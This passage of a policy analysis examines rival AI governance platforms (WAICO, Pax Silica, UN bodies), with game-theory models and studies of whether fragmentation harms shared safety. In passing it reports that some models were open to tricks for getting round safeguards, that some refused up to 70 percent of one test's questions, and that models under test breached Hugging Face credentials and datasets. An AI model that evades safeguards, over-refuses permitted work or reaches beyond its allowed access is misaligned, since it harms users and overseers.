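Britain's plan for the G20 makes most sense if governments compete over AI partly because they have no agreed place to settle their differences. Oweke similarly forecast that the lack of a credible centre would turn fragmentation into competition. Chatham House argues that the cause runs the other way, with the race between the United States and China preventing institutions for cooperation on shared risks from emerging. An accepted body would calm the rivalry if Oweke is right, but if Chatham House is right, a new body would probably attract only some governments or become one more rival platform.

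### How an open role could produce rival bodies

The case for blaming the missing body has four steps:

1. The leading AI powers and most other states do not accept any one body as the place to decide AI matters, so the leading role is open.
2. A state that founds or hosts the leading body can influence who joins and what members discuss, so the role is worth competing for.
3. States that dislike the existing bodies found their own.
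4. Each new body draws attention and money away from the others and makes them less universal, so the role stays open.

China and the United States have both behaved as step 2 predicts, by building WAICO around development and Pax Silica around supply chains.

The best-known account of step 3 is Morse and Keohane's *Contested multilateralism* (2014). It uses "competitive regime creation" for cases in which dissatisfied states set up a new institution to challenge the rules, practices or mission of an existing one. For this to happen, the states must first have failed to change the existing body from within, and they need a workable alternative. The old body must also fail to adapt, either because it doubts that they will leave or because some member or official blocks reform. Germany, for example, thought the International Energy Agency, which was founded after the oil shock of the 1970s,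 was too attached to fossil fuels. It led the creation of a separate agency for renewable energy, with support from Denmark and Spain. Seventy-five states signed up in January 2009 despite American resistance, and the United States had joined by 2013.

The same study covers a close precedent for Pax Silica. In 2002 a Spanish warship acting on American intelligence stopped a North Korean vessel carrying missiles, but had to release it because there was no legal basis for seizing the cargo. American officials thought it impractical to amend the UN treaty on the law of the sea, so in 2003 they launched an informal coalition with ten partners to intercept such shipments. By late 2012 it had more than 100 participants, but China, India, Brazil and South Africa were not among them. Helberg's wish for something more agile than the G7 or G20 follows similar reasoning.

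WAICO fits the theory less well. Morse and Keohane's definition covers challenges by outsiders such as China, which does not belong to the OECD or the G7 and could hardly reform them from within. But nobody had blocked China at the UN, where it obtained the Panel and the Dialogue it supported, and where the Assembly adopted China's 2024 resolution by consensus. WAICO's published aims contain no rules for developers that could conflict with anyone else's, so it challenges the mission of the Western clubs more than their rules.

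Morse and Keohane's examples also provide little support for step 1. Their definition requires an established body, so the examples cannot show what happens when there is none. The health cases even point the other way, because states can evidently found rivals to a recognised body too. The World Health Organization went largely unchallenged for thirty years, but between 1996 and 2002 it lost much of its authority over AIDS and vaccines to new bodies that donors preferred. Morse and Keohane did suggest that contests should be more common where several centres of authority overlap than where one dominates, which would help the missing-body argument. But they did not test the idea and said they were not offering an explanatory theory.

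The fourth step is true only in a limited sense. The UN Dialogue remains open to every member state no matter how many join WAICO, and Kenya and Kazakhstan have shown that a government can take part in several bodies. A new body can still make the power behind it less likely to recognize the others, because a power with its own forum has less need to accept someone else's.

### A game about where to meet

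*Contested multilateralism as credible signaling* (Faude and Parizek, 2020) compares an institution's defenders and challengers to players in the Battle of the Sexes, a textbook game in which a couple would rather spend the evening together than apart but disagree about where to go. A small example with invented numbers shows when a shared forum would help.

Suppose powers A and B each host a forum. If both meet in the same forum, the host gets a payoff of 3, because it sets the agenda, and the guest gets 2. If they stay apart, each gets 1. Meeting in either forum is then stable, meaning that neither power gains by changing its choice alone. A guest that left would drop from 2 to 1.

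The difficulty is that neither power knows which forum the other will choose. Game theorists model this with a mixed equilibrium, in which each power chooses at random, with odds that leave the other indifferent between its options. Each goes to its own forum two times in three. They meet only when one stays at home and the other travels, which happens with probability (2/3 × 1/3) + (1/3 × 2/3) = 4/9, so they miss each other five times in nine. Each averages about 1.67, less than even a guest would get at a meeting. In this version the missing body is the whole problem, and anything that led both powers to expect the same venue would solve it without loss to either.

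Now suppose that each power gets 2.2 if they stay apart. If B stays at home, A gets 2.2 in its own forum and 2 in B's. If B travels to A's forum, A gets 3 by staying at home and 2.2 by going elsewhere. Each power therefore does better by staying at home, whatever the other does. Separation is the only stable outcome, although the two would get 5 in total by meeting and get only 4.4 by staying apart. Taking turns as host would give each an average of 2.5, but the power that travelled first would have to trust the other to return the visit.

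A neutral forum changes the game again. Suppose each power gets 2.5 if both meet there, and a power that sits there alone gets 1. The table gives A's payoff first and B's second.

| | B at A's forum | B at B's forum | B at the neutral forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A at A's forum | 3, 2 | 2.2, 2.2 | 2.2, 1 |
| A at B's forum | 2.2, 2.2 | 2, 3 | 2.2, 1 |
| A at the neutral forum | 1, 2.2 | 1, 2.2 | 2.5, 2.5 |

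Meeting in the neutral forum is now stable, because a power's payoff would fall from 2.5 to 2.2 if it left. Separation is also stable, because a power's payoff would fall from 2.2 to 1 if it went to the neutral forum alone. If B will either stay at home or go to the neutral forum, A should go only if it thinks B is more than 80 percent likely to be there. A forum needs recognition as well as existence because recognition creates that expectation. The UN Dialogue already gives the two powers a place to meet, but the United States has given China little reason to think that it will bring serious business there.

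The game leaves out smaller states, which can attend both forums, and assumes that each power would admit the other. China has invited the United States into WAICO, but the United States built Pax Silica for partners it trusts. The game also assumes that the powers are choosing where to discuss one subject. Yurieva, in *Who moves next in the global AI race?*, points out that the American coalition organises infrastructure and the Chinese one governance, so the two are not playing the same game. That objection is stronger for chip supply than for national AI rules, which both powers are trying to influence in many of the same countries.

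### The place WAICO was designed to fill

The most detailed attempt to locate WAICO among the existing bodies is a draft of June 2026, written mostly at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, picked fifteen prominent instruments and institutions and read the public documents behind each. They gave every text 0, 0.5 or 1 for its emphasis on each of several principles, and combined five of these scores in an index:

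orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

They also placed each case on a scale of membership from 0 (a club) to 1 (universal), and gave it one point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. These are ten of the fifteen results:

| Instrument or institution | Orientation | Breadth of membership | Formal machinery (0–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
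| WAICO, as proposed | +2.0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| BRICS statement on AI | +2.0 | 0.40 | 1 |
| China's 2023 initiative | +1.5 | 1.00 | 1 |
| African Union AI strategy | +1.5 | 0.33 | 2 |
| UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics | +1.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| UN Panel and UN Dialogue | 0.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| Bletchley summit | −1.0 | 0.60 | 2 |
| OECD principles | −1.0 | 0.50 | 4 |
| Council of Europe convention | −1.5 | 0.40 | 4 |
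| EU AI Act | −2.0 | 0.33 | 5 |

Western bodies lean towards rights and safety and have limited membership. African and BRICS texts stress development, but those groups are not open to all countries either. The UN's bodies are open to all but fall near the middle between these positions. Only WAICO and the Chinese initiative that preceded it combine universal membership with a strong lean towards sovereignty and development. Guey and colleagues argue that the near absence of other bodies with this combination best explains why China is creating WAICO.

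The nearly empty area may be less empty than it looks. The index has three positive terms and two negative ones, so it runs from −2 to +3, and a text that fully stressed all five principles would score +1, not 0. UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, is open to all and scores exactly +1, which puts it outside the area. China's 2023 initiative scores only half a point higher and falls inside. Half a point is the smallest step in the scoring, so a different judgement about one principle could give the two the same score. Guey and colleagues published their scores so that others could contest them, but they did not measure how far independent coders would agree.

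The coding of WAICO also relied on its founders' stated intentions a month before anyone signed the agreement, while several of the texts it was compared with had been negotiated line by line by governments. Early declarations tend to be broad and generous. The signed agreement would probably raise WAICO's score for formal machinery, since the organisation now has a charter and a list of members.

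Another of their findings is more robust. None of the eight Western and like-minded cases put development at the centre, and most scored zero on it, while six of the other seven gave it a high priority. A half-point change in a score would not close a gap that wide. The gap helps explain why poorer states wanted to join an organisation such as WAICO, but it explains less well why China founded one in 2026, because the gap had existed for years.

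The signatures since July largely match three predictions by Guey and colleagues. WAICO's members lean towards developing countries that are absent from Western clubs. The presence of Belarus and Iran suggests that no test of political values has kept anyone out. The overlap with the Global Partnership on AI is small, though at least three states (Brazil, Senegal and Serbia) belong to both. These results don't show which of the two explanations is right, because WAICO would probably attract the same members whether China was filling a gap or competing with the United States.

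For *The emerging regime complex for artificial intelligence* (2025), Johannes Geith, Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg coded more than a hundred AI governance institutions. According to Guey and colleagues' summary, they found a field with no hierarchy, concentrated in Europe, in which the institutions differ only weakly in the work they do. The study followed a research agenda set out in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), where Tallberg, Erman and colleagues noted that scholars had paid more attention to uses of AI than to the emerging system of global rules. In *The Birth of the AI Regime Complex*, Geith describes a dataset that covers 2015 to 2024 and measures the field's scale, diversity, density and hierarchy.

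Guey and colleagues compared what a few institutions stand for, while Geith, Lundgren and Tallberg mapped how a great many relate to one another but stopped before WAICO and Pax Silica existed. Weak specialisation gives some support to the missing-body argument, because bodies that do similar work are more likely to compete. But the field was already crowded and leaderless before the two rival camps formed, so overlapping bodies can evidently exist for years without dividing into camps. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicted the overlap more than a year before China proposed WAICO.

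### The reverse explanation

If great-power rivalry comes first, the lack of a recognised body is a result of it. According to Chatham House, the American and Chinese governments both hope that artificial general intelligence, or "superintelligence", will give the winner a strategic advantage that no rival could match. A government that believes this has good reason to avoid any forum that might slow it down. In the game, this belief raises the value of staying apart above 2, probably by more for the United States, which is ahead. Yurieva puts private AI investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, although Chinese state funds make the true gap smaller. In June 2026 Secretary of State Marco Rubio argued for Pax Silica by telling senators that American leadership "is not permanent".

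WAICO's history favours this view. The UN's members had agreed to create the UN Dialogue ten months before Premier Li proposed WAICO, and China supported the Dialogue, so China cannot have founded WAICO simply because states had nowhere to meet.

Defenders of the missing-body argument can correctly reply that the leading role was still open, because the UN Dialogue is representative but not recognised. But the Dialogue lacks recognition mainly because the United States refuses to give it any, and the United States would also refuse to recognise a second universal forum.

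The timing is a problem for both explanations. The leading powers recognised no AI body in 2019 or 2023 either, yet the United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration, and the rival platforms took shape only between December 2025 and July 2026. The lack of a recognised body therefore cannot by itself explain why the platforms appeared when they did. Neither can the rivalry, which is older than the platforms. The United States imposed sweeping controls on sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, yet in 2024 the General Assembly adopted by consensus one AI resolution sponsored by the United States and another sponsored by China.

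American policy changed in between. The second Trump administration refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration in February 2025, then rejected global governance of AI altogether. Some of its reasons, such as the fear of over-regulation, have little to do with China. Li made his proposal five months after Paris, when China could present itself as the more cooperative power. The rivalry made both governments want to lead, and the American withdrawal gave China an opening that it might otherwise have had to compete for inside the UN.

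On this evidence, the rivalry better explains why no body is recognised. The lack of a recognised body is a better explanation for how easily the platforms have found members. Three years ago most governments belonged to no significant AI forum, and a state such as Togo or Laos would have had less reason to join a Chinese organisation if it already had a useful place elsewhere. With a recognised body, the two powers would probably still have competed, but over fewer undecided states.

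### Different meanings of safety

Guo and Zhang (2026) argue in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* that neither rivalry nor weak coordination is a sufficient explanation. They say the United States, the EU and China use the same words for different things, so no forum could easily combine their rules.

They collected official policy texts from 2023 to 2025 and used software to map which terms appeared together within a 15-word window more often than chance would predict, producing a network of linked words each for the EU, the US and China. In the EU's texts, "safety" is most closely tied to "health", as in rules for medical devices, and enforcement centres on assessing and certifying products before sale. In the American texts, safety is tied to "robustness" and "reliability", and enforcement is spread across sectors such as education, employment and finance. The Chinese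 word *anquan*, which covers both safety and security, is most closely tied to "stability", and enforcement centres on the content that AI systems generate and how providers label it.

Guo and Zhang call this "structural incommensurability" and conclude that the three are not governing the same object. A European inspector would check whether a product meets health and rights standards, while a Chinese inspector would check whether a service could disturb social order. Neither could accept the other's certificate, because it would cover a different requirement.

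The evidence for the three countries is uneven. In the American texts, "robustness" and "reliability" each appear in only 15 windows, the number a single use would produce, because the 15-word window moves one word at a time. The European link between safety and health rests on hundreds of windows. The American texts also include President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025. Guo and Zhang warn that policy texts may differ from what officials do.

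Even if the study is right about the vocabulary, differences of this kind need not produce rival camps. The EU and the United States are about as far apart as any pair in the study, but they work together in the OECD, the network of safety institutes and Pax Silica. All three also share some concerns, since none wants criminals to use a model to attack its power grid. The finding is a better guide to what a shared body could do than to why rival camps form. Such a body would struggle to write one standard for "safe AI", but it might agree on a short list of specific dangers that each government could describe in its own terms.

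### The development bank and the cybercrime treaty

In two earlier contests, a rival appeared beside a body that already worked. One was in development finance, where the World Bank had long held the central position when China proposed the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank. China objected to how votes were divided at the World Bank. A reform announced in 2010 raised the share of developing and transition countries from 42.60 to 47.19 percent, which China thought far too little. According to Faude and Parizek, China has about 4.5 percent of the votes at the World Bank, roughly a sixth of its share in the bank it founded. If China had only wanted more roads and power lines in Asia, it could have put more money into the existing Asian Development Bank at less cost and risk.

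A recognised body therefore did not prevent a rival, but it strongly influenced the rival's conduct. China and 21 other Asian states signed the first agreement in October 2014. China then agreed that the new bank would respect established lending practice, because governments with close ties to Washington would not join otherwise. A former senior World Bank official guided the drafting of the new bank's mandate, which was modelled on the World Bank's. By July 2019 the new bank had prepared 55 percent of its approved investments jointly with other development banks. The World Bank led the supervision of the projects it shared with the new bank.

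Faude and Parizek explain this outcome by treating the founding of a new institution as a signal. Because founding one is expensive and risky, it convinces the defenders of the old institution that the challengers are serious, and the two sides can bargain again with better information. Their explanation requires an existing institution that produces gains and divides them unevenly, two groups of about equal power, and a willingness on both sides to make concessions. AI governance lacks such an established institution, and the Trump administration shows little interest in concessions. WAICO also has no equivalent of the World Bank to copy and no G7 members who could make good practice a condition of joining. On this reading, the missing body matters less for whether rivals emerge than for what happens to them afterwards.

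The cybercrime case began with the Budapest Convention, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2001. The treaty helps police in one country obtain electronic evidence from another, and more than 70 states have joined, including the United States and Japan. China stayed out. Russia, then a member of the Council, refused to sign because it objected to a clause that lets investigators reach some data stored in another country without asking that country's authorities.

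Russia took the matter to the General Assembly. In December 2019 the Assembly voted 79 to 60, with 33 abstentions, to start work on a new treaty. Western governments had opposed the idea but took part in the talks, and the final text took many of its offences from the Budapest Convention. The Assembly adopted it without a vote in December 2024. More than 60 states, not including the United States, signed it in Hanoi the following October, and it now exists alongside the Budapest Convention.

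The 2019 vote was close to the committee vote on Russia's AI resolution, which also had 79 states in favour. The cybercrime case shows that a divided vote on a Russian text can lead to an agreed text five years later. It also suggests that partial recognition is enough to provoke a challenge, which supports the missing-body argument more than the bank example does. But police forces on both sides gain from catching fraudsters, and no government expected a decisive strategic advantage from staying out. A shared forum helps most when states gain little from staying apart, as in this case.

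### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Researchers could most cleanly test Morse and Keohane's suggestion that contests are more common where authority is divided by comparing many fields, some with one dominant body and some without, and counting the rival institutions that states founded in each decade. They would need to account for tension between the great powers, which may produce both divided authority and new rivals.

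Geith's dataset would be a useful start for testing the two explanations on AI alone if someone extended it to 2026 and dated each new body. If the missing-body argument is right, states should found institutions mainly on subjects that nobody covers, such as access to computing power. If the reverse explanation is right, new institutions should appear soon after hostile moves, such as new chip controls, and often on subjects that other bodies already cover. WAICO fits both explanations, since it concentrates on a neglected subject and came soon after the United States turned away from global governance.

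A more direct test would come if both powers used one venue for a real decision. The nearest candidates are their bilateral dialogue and Britain's G20 presidency. If Washington and Beijing settled a narrow matter there, such as reporting serious accidents, and then recruited less eagerly for Pax Silica and WAICO, the missing body would look like a more important cause of the rivalry. But the two governments are most likely to accept a common venue when relations have already improved, and that improvement might explain the weaker recruiting. An agreement reached after a shocking accident, while relations were still bad, would be better evidence.

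American politics may provide another test. If a later president supported the UN Panel and the UN Dialogue but kept the chip controls, the United States would recognize the UN bodies while much of the rivalry remained. China would then have to decide whether to move business from WAICO to the UN, as its statements about the UN's central role imply it should.

Guterres's proposed $3 billion fund could help show why the smaller members joined WAICO. If the fund opened and governments that had joined for training and computing power began to take those needs to the UN, that would suggest that they had joined because they had no alternative. If they kept using both, the rival platforms would have an appeal that a better UN would not remove.

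## Whether rival platforms weaken protection against shared dangers

Even if great-power rivalry explains the platforms better than the lack of a forum does, the platforms could themselves weaken protection against accidents, misuse and loss of control. Oweke expects fragmentation to make cross-border harm of this kind more likely.

Oweke does not trace the steps from fragmentation to harm. There are four likely ones:

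- Warnings stay inside a bloc, so other countries learn of a danger late or never.
- Governments in one bloc do not accept tests from another, so flaws that one side has found go unnoticed on the other.
- Platforms compete for members by asking little of them.
- States and developers choose whichever body makes the lightest demands.

A bloc here means any group of states that cooperate closely, whether or not they share a platform.

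### What an unshared warning costs

Suppose that blocs A and B both use a model with a dangerous flaw, and each bloc's testers independently have a 0.6 probability of finding it. If the blocs share their findings, the probability that each learns of the flaw rises from 0.6 to 0.84. These numbers are invented to illustrate how much communication between the blocs can matter.

| Who finds the flaw | Probability | Exposed without sharing | Exposed with sharing |
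|---|---|---|---|
| Both blocs | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 | Neither | Neither |
| Only A | 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 | B | Neither |
| Only B | 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 | A | Neither |
| Neither bloc | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 | Both | Both |

Without sharing, the probability that at least one bloc stays exposed is 0.24 + 0.24 + 0.16 = 0.64. With sharing, it is 0.16. Each bloc's own probability of staying exposed falls by less, from 0.4 to 0.16, but this requires no extra testing.

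The assumption of independence matters most. Testers who use the same methods tend to miss the same flaws. If each bloc still had a 0.6 chance of finding the flaw, but the chance that both found it was 0.48, sharing would reduce the risk only from 0.52 to 0.28. The example also assumes that a bloc believes the warning, repairs the flaw at once and keeps testing just as hard when it can rely on the other bloc. Rivals may not believe each other. If American spies urged a Chinese agency to change its encryption, the agency could reasonably suspect a trick.

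There is a little evidence that different testers notice different things. In 2025 the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*. Anthropic found that two of OpenAI's models offered little resistance to requests for help with terrorist attacks and bioweapons. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models were more vulnerable to certain tricks for getting round their safeguards, and that they refused up to 70 percent of the questions in one test. Because the companies examined different models, these results do not measure how far their searches overlap. The exercise shows that commercial rivals can test each other's products when both expect to benefit.

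Sharing also carries a risk, because a warning can reach an attacker. Suppose only A has found the flaw, and an attacker has a 0.2 chance of finding it independently and could then strike all of B's systems. If A keeps quiet, B expects to lose 20 percent of its systems. If A warns B, suppose leaks raise the attacker's chance to 0.5. B then expects to lose half of the systems it has not yet repaired, so the warning helps only if B repairs more than 60 percent of all its systems before the attack. That is realistic for a software update that installs itself overnight, but not for a repair that takes years.

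### How the warning about encryption travelled

Encryption turns data into a form that only someone with the right key can read. In the months before December 2026, while testing unreleased models, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet. In a joint statement on December 5, the companies said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They did not name the affected methods or publish how they had found the weaknesses.

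*UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. The centre's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called the discovery new and valid, but referred questions about the discoverer's identity to the US National Security Agency (NSA). At least one American company, the internet security firm Cloudflare, also had inside information. Its head, Matthew Prince, wrote that it had been briefed but could not yet give all the details, according to LBC's *Government not underestimating threat to online security, minister insists*.

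Everyone else got a public warning on December 2, when the NSA announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting encryption now in use. Germany's cybersecurity agency responded the next day. Its president, Claudia Plattner, said that on current information she could not reliably rule out a threat to existing encryption methods in the foreseeable future, according to Arab News' *Germany's cybersecurity agency urges AI-proof encryption upgrades*. Politico reported, according to Zerkalo, that European officials were trying to assess the risk and calm the public without reliable information. The Belgian cryptographer Bart Preneel told Politico that he expected Europeans to receive the most important information late.

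Outsiders could not be sure which discovery the NSA meant. Two days before the NSA's warning, Anthropic had published separate research on a theoretical attack against the newer "post-quantum" methods, which are designed to withstand future quantum computers. Some news reports treated the two as one story until Whitehouse explained that they were separate. American officials added to the confusion. The NSA spoke of a significant threat, but in a joint statement with two other US agencies it said there was no immediate and widespread one. ITPro's *Confused by warnings?* quotes a security executive, Steve Povolny, who thought these statements were about different questions. The threat today is limited, but spies are already storing encrypted data in the hope of reading it later.

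None of these accounts describes the UN Panel, the UN Dialogue, WAICO, Pax Silica or the network of safety institutes as helping to pass on the warning. These bodies may have been involved in secret, but there is no public sign that any government considered using them. TGCOM24's *L'IA può indebolire la crittografia* reported an emergency meeting of European intelligence chiefs on the threat, but the chiefs met as intelligence services, not through any of these bodies.

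Pax Silica's own members were also divided between insiders and outsiders. Britain, Germany and the EU all belong to it, but only Britain is known to have received a classified briefing. Britain has shared intelligence with the United States since the 1940s, in an alliance that also includes Australia, Canada and New Zealand, and this explains its early access better than any AI platform does. A universal body would not have done better, because the NSA breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones and would be very unlikely to send details of a new weakness to a forum that includes Russia and China.

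Secrecy about the method was probably right, because defenders need years to replace encryption. The two companies plan to finish replacing their own in the first half of 2027, but Britain's national timetable runs to 2035, as CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat* notes. By the arithmetic above, a leaked method would help attackers far more than defenders. Advice to switch to newer encryption reveals much less, and it reached every government at the same time, including those in WAICO. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* points out that thieves could still steal any code-breaking method the companies hold, so keeping it among a few people reduces the danger without removing it.

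The case shows that detailed warnings do stay inside a small circle, but the claim that rival platforms keep them there is unsupported. Even members of one bloc can fail to warn each other. iTnews' *Poor data sharing undermining EU cyber defences* (2026) found this problem inside the EU, which has stronger common institutions than any AI platform.

### Whether a test counts on both sides

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government institute, launched the Chinese evaluation initiative in July 2026 at the ITU's summit in Geneva, about a week before the WAICO agreement was signed in Shanghai. It asked other organisations to share their benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for comparing models) and their capacity to run tests. An American company can take part in the ITU's work without joining a Chinese organisation, so the choice of venue is a modest sign that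 China wants its tests to be accepted beyond China and its partners.

The worry that this initiative and the safety institutes' network will diverge is still mostly about the future. Tanner and colleagues record no case of a government rejecting a test because a rival bloc had run it, and few governments yet require tests that another could reject. Such rejections are plausible, especially since American and Chinese regulators check for different things, but nobody has observed one.

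Secrecy is a more immediate obstacle than rival certificates. Chatham House judges that China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential model weights (trained parameters) and training processes. The American system is also becoming more secret. Trump's order of June 2026 set up a classified process for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". It put the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency in charge, and gave the agency that houses the American testing centre a consultative role. Tanner and colleagues found it unclear whether the government's early access to models would feed into that centre's tests at all. If two parts of one government may not share results with each other, foreign testers can expect to receive few of them.

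*Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026) relays Axios's description of NSA oversight of unreleased models as "a secret regulatory regime", under which the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. A foreign hospital or bank that uses a later version of such a model would have good reason to ask what worried the NSA. It has no right to find out, and would not gain one if its government joined a different platform.

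Testing is easier when developers publish a model's weights. British or Kenyan officials can download a Chinese open-weight model and examine it for as long as they like without Beijing's permission. They cannot do this with the best American models, whose developers keep the weights private. China's government does, however, guard its own laboratories closely.

### Incident reports that do not add up

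Governments also learn about dangers from reports of past incidents. The OECD has a set of categories for classifying AI incidents, and the officials behind the G7's Hiroshima framework have been encouraging companies to use it. In the United States, California's law SB 53 provides for public reporting in four categories of risk. According to Tanner and colleagues, California and New York have coordinated their definitions of an AI incident because comparisons are unreliable when jurisdictions count incidents differently.

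Suppose two countries use the same AI model, but one records every near miss and the other records only events that injured someone. The model will appear more dangerous in the first country even if it behaves identically in both. Now suppose that a faulty medical model gives three bad dosage recommendations in each of ten countries, and each national office needs ten similar reports before it investigates. No office would investigate, although a single office with all thirty reports would have acted after the first ten.

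The differences that worried the forum's participants are mostly between American states and among governments that already belong to the same clubs, so rival platforms are responsible for little of this. Neither WAICO nor Pax Silica has announced a system for reporting accidents, so there are no competing systems to reconcile. A common format would help only with incidents that somebody reports, and many happen inside companies. Forum participants complained that outsiders see little of how laboratories manage risk. One found this more alarming after OpenAI researchers testing unreleased models breached internal datasets and credentials at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download.

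### Competing for members by asking little

WAICO and Pax Silica both require little of their members on safety. Tanner and colleagues report that forum participants described WAICO as more of an optics exercise than a source of clear commitments.

Competition for members may discourage both platforms from setting strict safety rules, since they are courting some of the same governments. If either required members to allow inspections of their models or report accidents, a candidate could lean towards the other. Chatham House adds that middle powers have become less interested in strict governance because they worry about access to advanced technology. A government asking Washington for chips or Beijing for training is unlikely to insist on safety conditions at the same time.

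But commitments were weak before this competition began. The OECD's 2019 principles are not binding, and neither are the summit pledges that followed. A single universal forum would also tend to produce weak commitments, because every government would have to accept the text. Chatham House fears that the UN's search for consensus will reduce agreements on AI to the lowest common denominator.

Competition can also raise standards when the members a platform most wants demand them, as happened at the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank. The EU could try the same with WAICO by making its membership conditional on accident reporting. EU ministers have shown some interest in stronger rules. On December 1, Hungary's technology minister, Zoltán Tanács, urged the EU to press for an international agreement, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had again called for slower development of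 the most advanced AI, according to Newsbomb's *Politico για Anthropic*. Hungary had already proposed requiring independent evaluators in advanced AI laboratories.

The platforms' demands are observably low, but competition is only a plausible cause. Better evidence would be a draft safety obligation that negotiators dropped because a prospective member threatened to join the rival platform.

### Choosing the lightest demands

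Developers choose where to sell a model and who gets early access to it, but they do not join platforms as states do. National law affects their choices far more than WAICO or Pax Silica does.

Europe's experience with Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at hacking, is the best evidence that strict rules can drive developers away. In spring 2026 Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations so they could find and fix weaknesses in their software before attackers found them. *Europe should blame itself for its Mythos exclusion*, published by CEPA, an American think tank that studies European policy, reports that Europe received no institutional access and no hands-on briefing. The EU's AI Act applies to a model once a company places it on the European market, and a model that can hack on its own would face strict scrutiny. CEPA regards the exclusion as a rational response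 to European rules, a shortage of European expertise and Washington's distrust of its allies.

CEPA's account does not show how much each cause contributed. Washington's distrust alone might have been enough, since most European governments also seem not to have received the encryption warning. Still, a law meant to make dangerous models safer for Europeans may have delayed the help that European defenders needed against those models. Compulsory evaluators like those Hungary proposes could make such delays worse if only the EU required them, but not if the United States did too.

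Governments have also eased their own requirements. The EU has postponed the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months. Chatham House attributes Europe's wider retreat to pressure from industry, fear of an American backlash and worries about growth. Earlier, France and Germany cited competitiveness when they successfully lobbied for weaker requirements on general-purpose models, which developers use to build other products.

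Companies have been observed choosing between legal systems to avoid stricter rules, but there is no evidence that they choose between platforms for this reason. Neither the UN bodies nor WAICO nor Pax Silica imposes a safety duty on developers, so a company gains nothing by preferring one to another. If one platform adopted serious duties, companies could avoid them by moving to a country outside it, and its members would need to prevent that.

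### Chinese models inside American companies

Separate governance has not kept Chinese models out of the United States. On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported that American companies, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, easy to customise and good. The chairs called the trend a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They wanted to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

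A flaw in a Chinese model may therefore affect an American food delivery service as well as a ministry in Laos. In the worked example, both blocs use the same model, and in this market they increasingly do. The spread also makes flaws harder to fix, because a company that runs its own copy has to install the corrected version itself and may have changed the original so much that the correction no longer fits. If a Chinese regulator found the flaw first, it would have no established way to warn users in California.

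Misuse presents a similar problem. The NCSC judged that capable open-source models probably make it easier to build AI tools for both attack and defence. No platform can control who downloads a model once its developer has published it, and criminals can use it whether or not their government has joined a platform. Participants in the Brookings-CEPS forum saw Chinese companies moving towards staged releases under commercial pressure, so the most capable models may become less freely available. They also suggested that the United States and China might cooperate on incidents involving open-weight models.

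### Similar lists of dangers, and a race between companies

Some evidence suggests that the platforms are less divided than their number implies. The UN Panel's report and the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the Bletchley summit, list similar concerns, including threats to biosecurity, disruption of labour markets, cyberattacks and harassment with faked images. Both find gaps in how developers measure and reduce risks before release. Yoshua Bengio has led the work on both, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. Stronger evidence is that the safety reports' categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk also appear in Chinese AI law, as forum participants noted, and that Chinese officials are using them to track problems.

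Because both sides share a list of dangers, their officials would understand each other's warnings, and the obstacle to sharing those warnings is unwillingness more than differences in vocabulary. Governments that share a list may still act differently. Participants disagreed about whether Chinese policymakers would take catastrophic risks seriously before they had evidence of AI that matches human abilities.

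The commercial race among AI developers may weaken protection more than the rival platforms do. Chatham House argues that developers have strong business reasons to withhold information about what their systems can do and strong security reasons not to disclose vulnerabilities. Regulators are short of the money and skills to uncover this information themselves. Chatham House cites estimates that the largest cloud companies would spend $527 billion on infrastructure in 2026, while the EU set aside €1 billion to implement and enforce the AI Act. Merging every platform into one would do little to close that gap.

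The encryption case only partly supports Chatham House's view. OpenAI and Anthropic compete fiercely, yet both reported their findings and then issued a joint statement. Competition seems instead to affect whether they stop their research. According to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research. Both appear to be continuing. They argued that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making the same discoveries, and pointed out that American laboratories are not the only ones doing such research.

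One government's request for a pause may achieve little, because laboratories elsewhere could carry on. A forum that included both China and the United States could at least discuss a pause that applied to laboratories in both countries. LBC reported that Prime Minister Burnham plans to raise the need for international guardrails at the G20 summit in Miami. However, the G20 has no staff who could check whether a laboratory had stopped.

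## Whether rival platforms raise the risk of conflict between states

Even if the United States and China agreed to pause some line of AI research, each would worry that the other's laboratories were continuing it in secret. Such worries can push two states towards war even when neither wants it. Pax Silica and WAICO may add to these worries, because each power now watches which countries join the other's group and has to guess why.

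### How joining one side can alarm the other

The political scientist John Herz coined the term "security dilemma" in 1950. Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma is worst when states cannot tell defensive preparations from offensive ones and when attack is easier than defence. A border minefield creates little of this problem because it cannot be used to invade. Advanced chips create much more, since the same data centre can train a model to read x-rays or to break into a rival's power grid, and outsiders cannot easily tell which. The encryption discoveries suggest that attackers may also have an advantage for a while.

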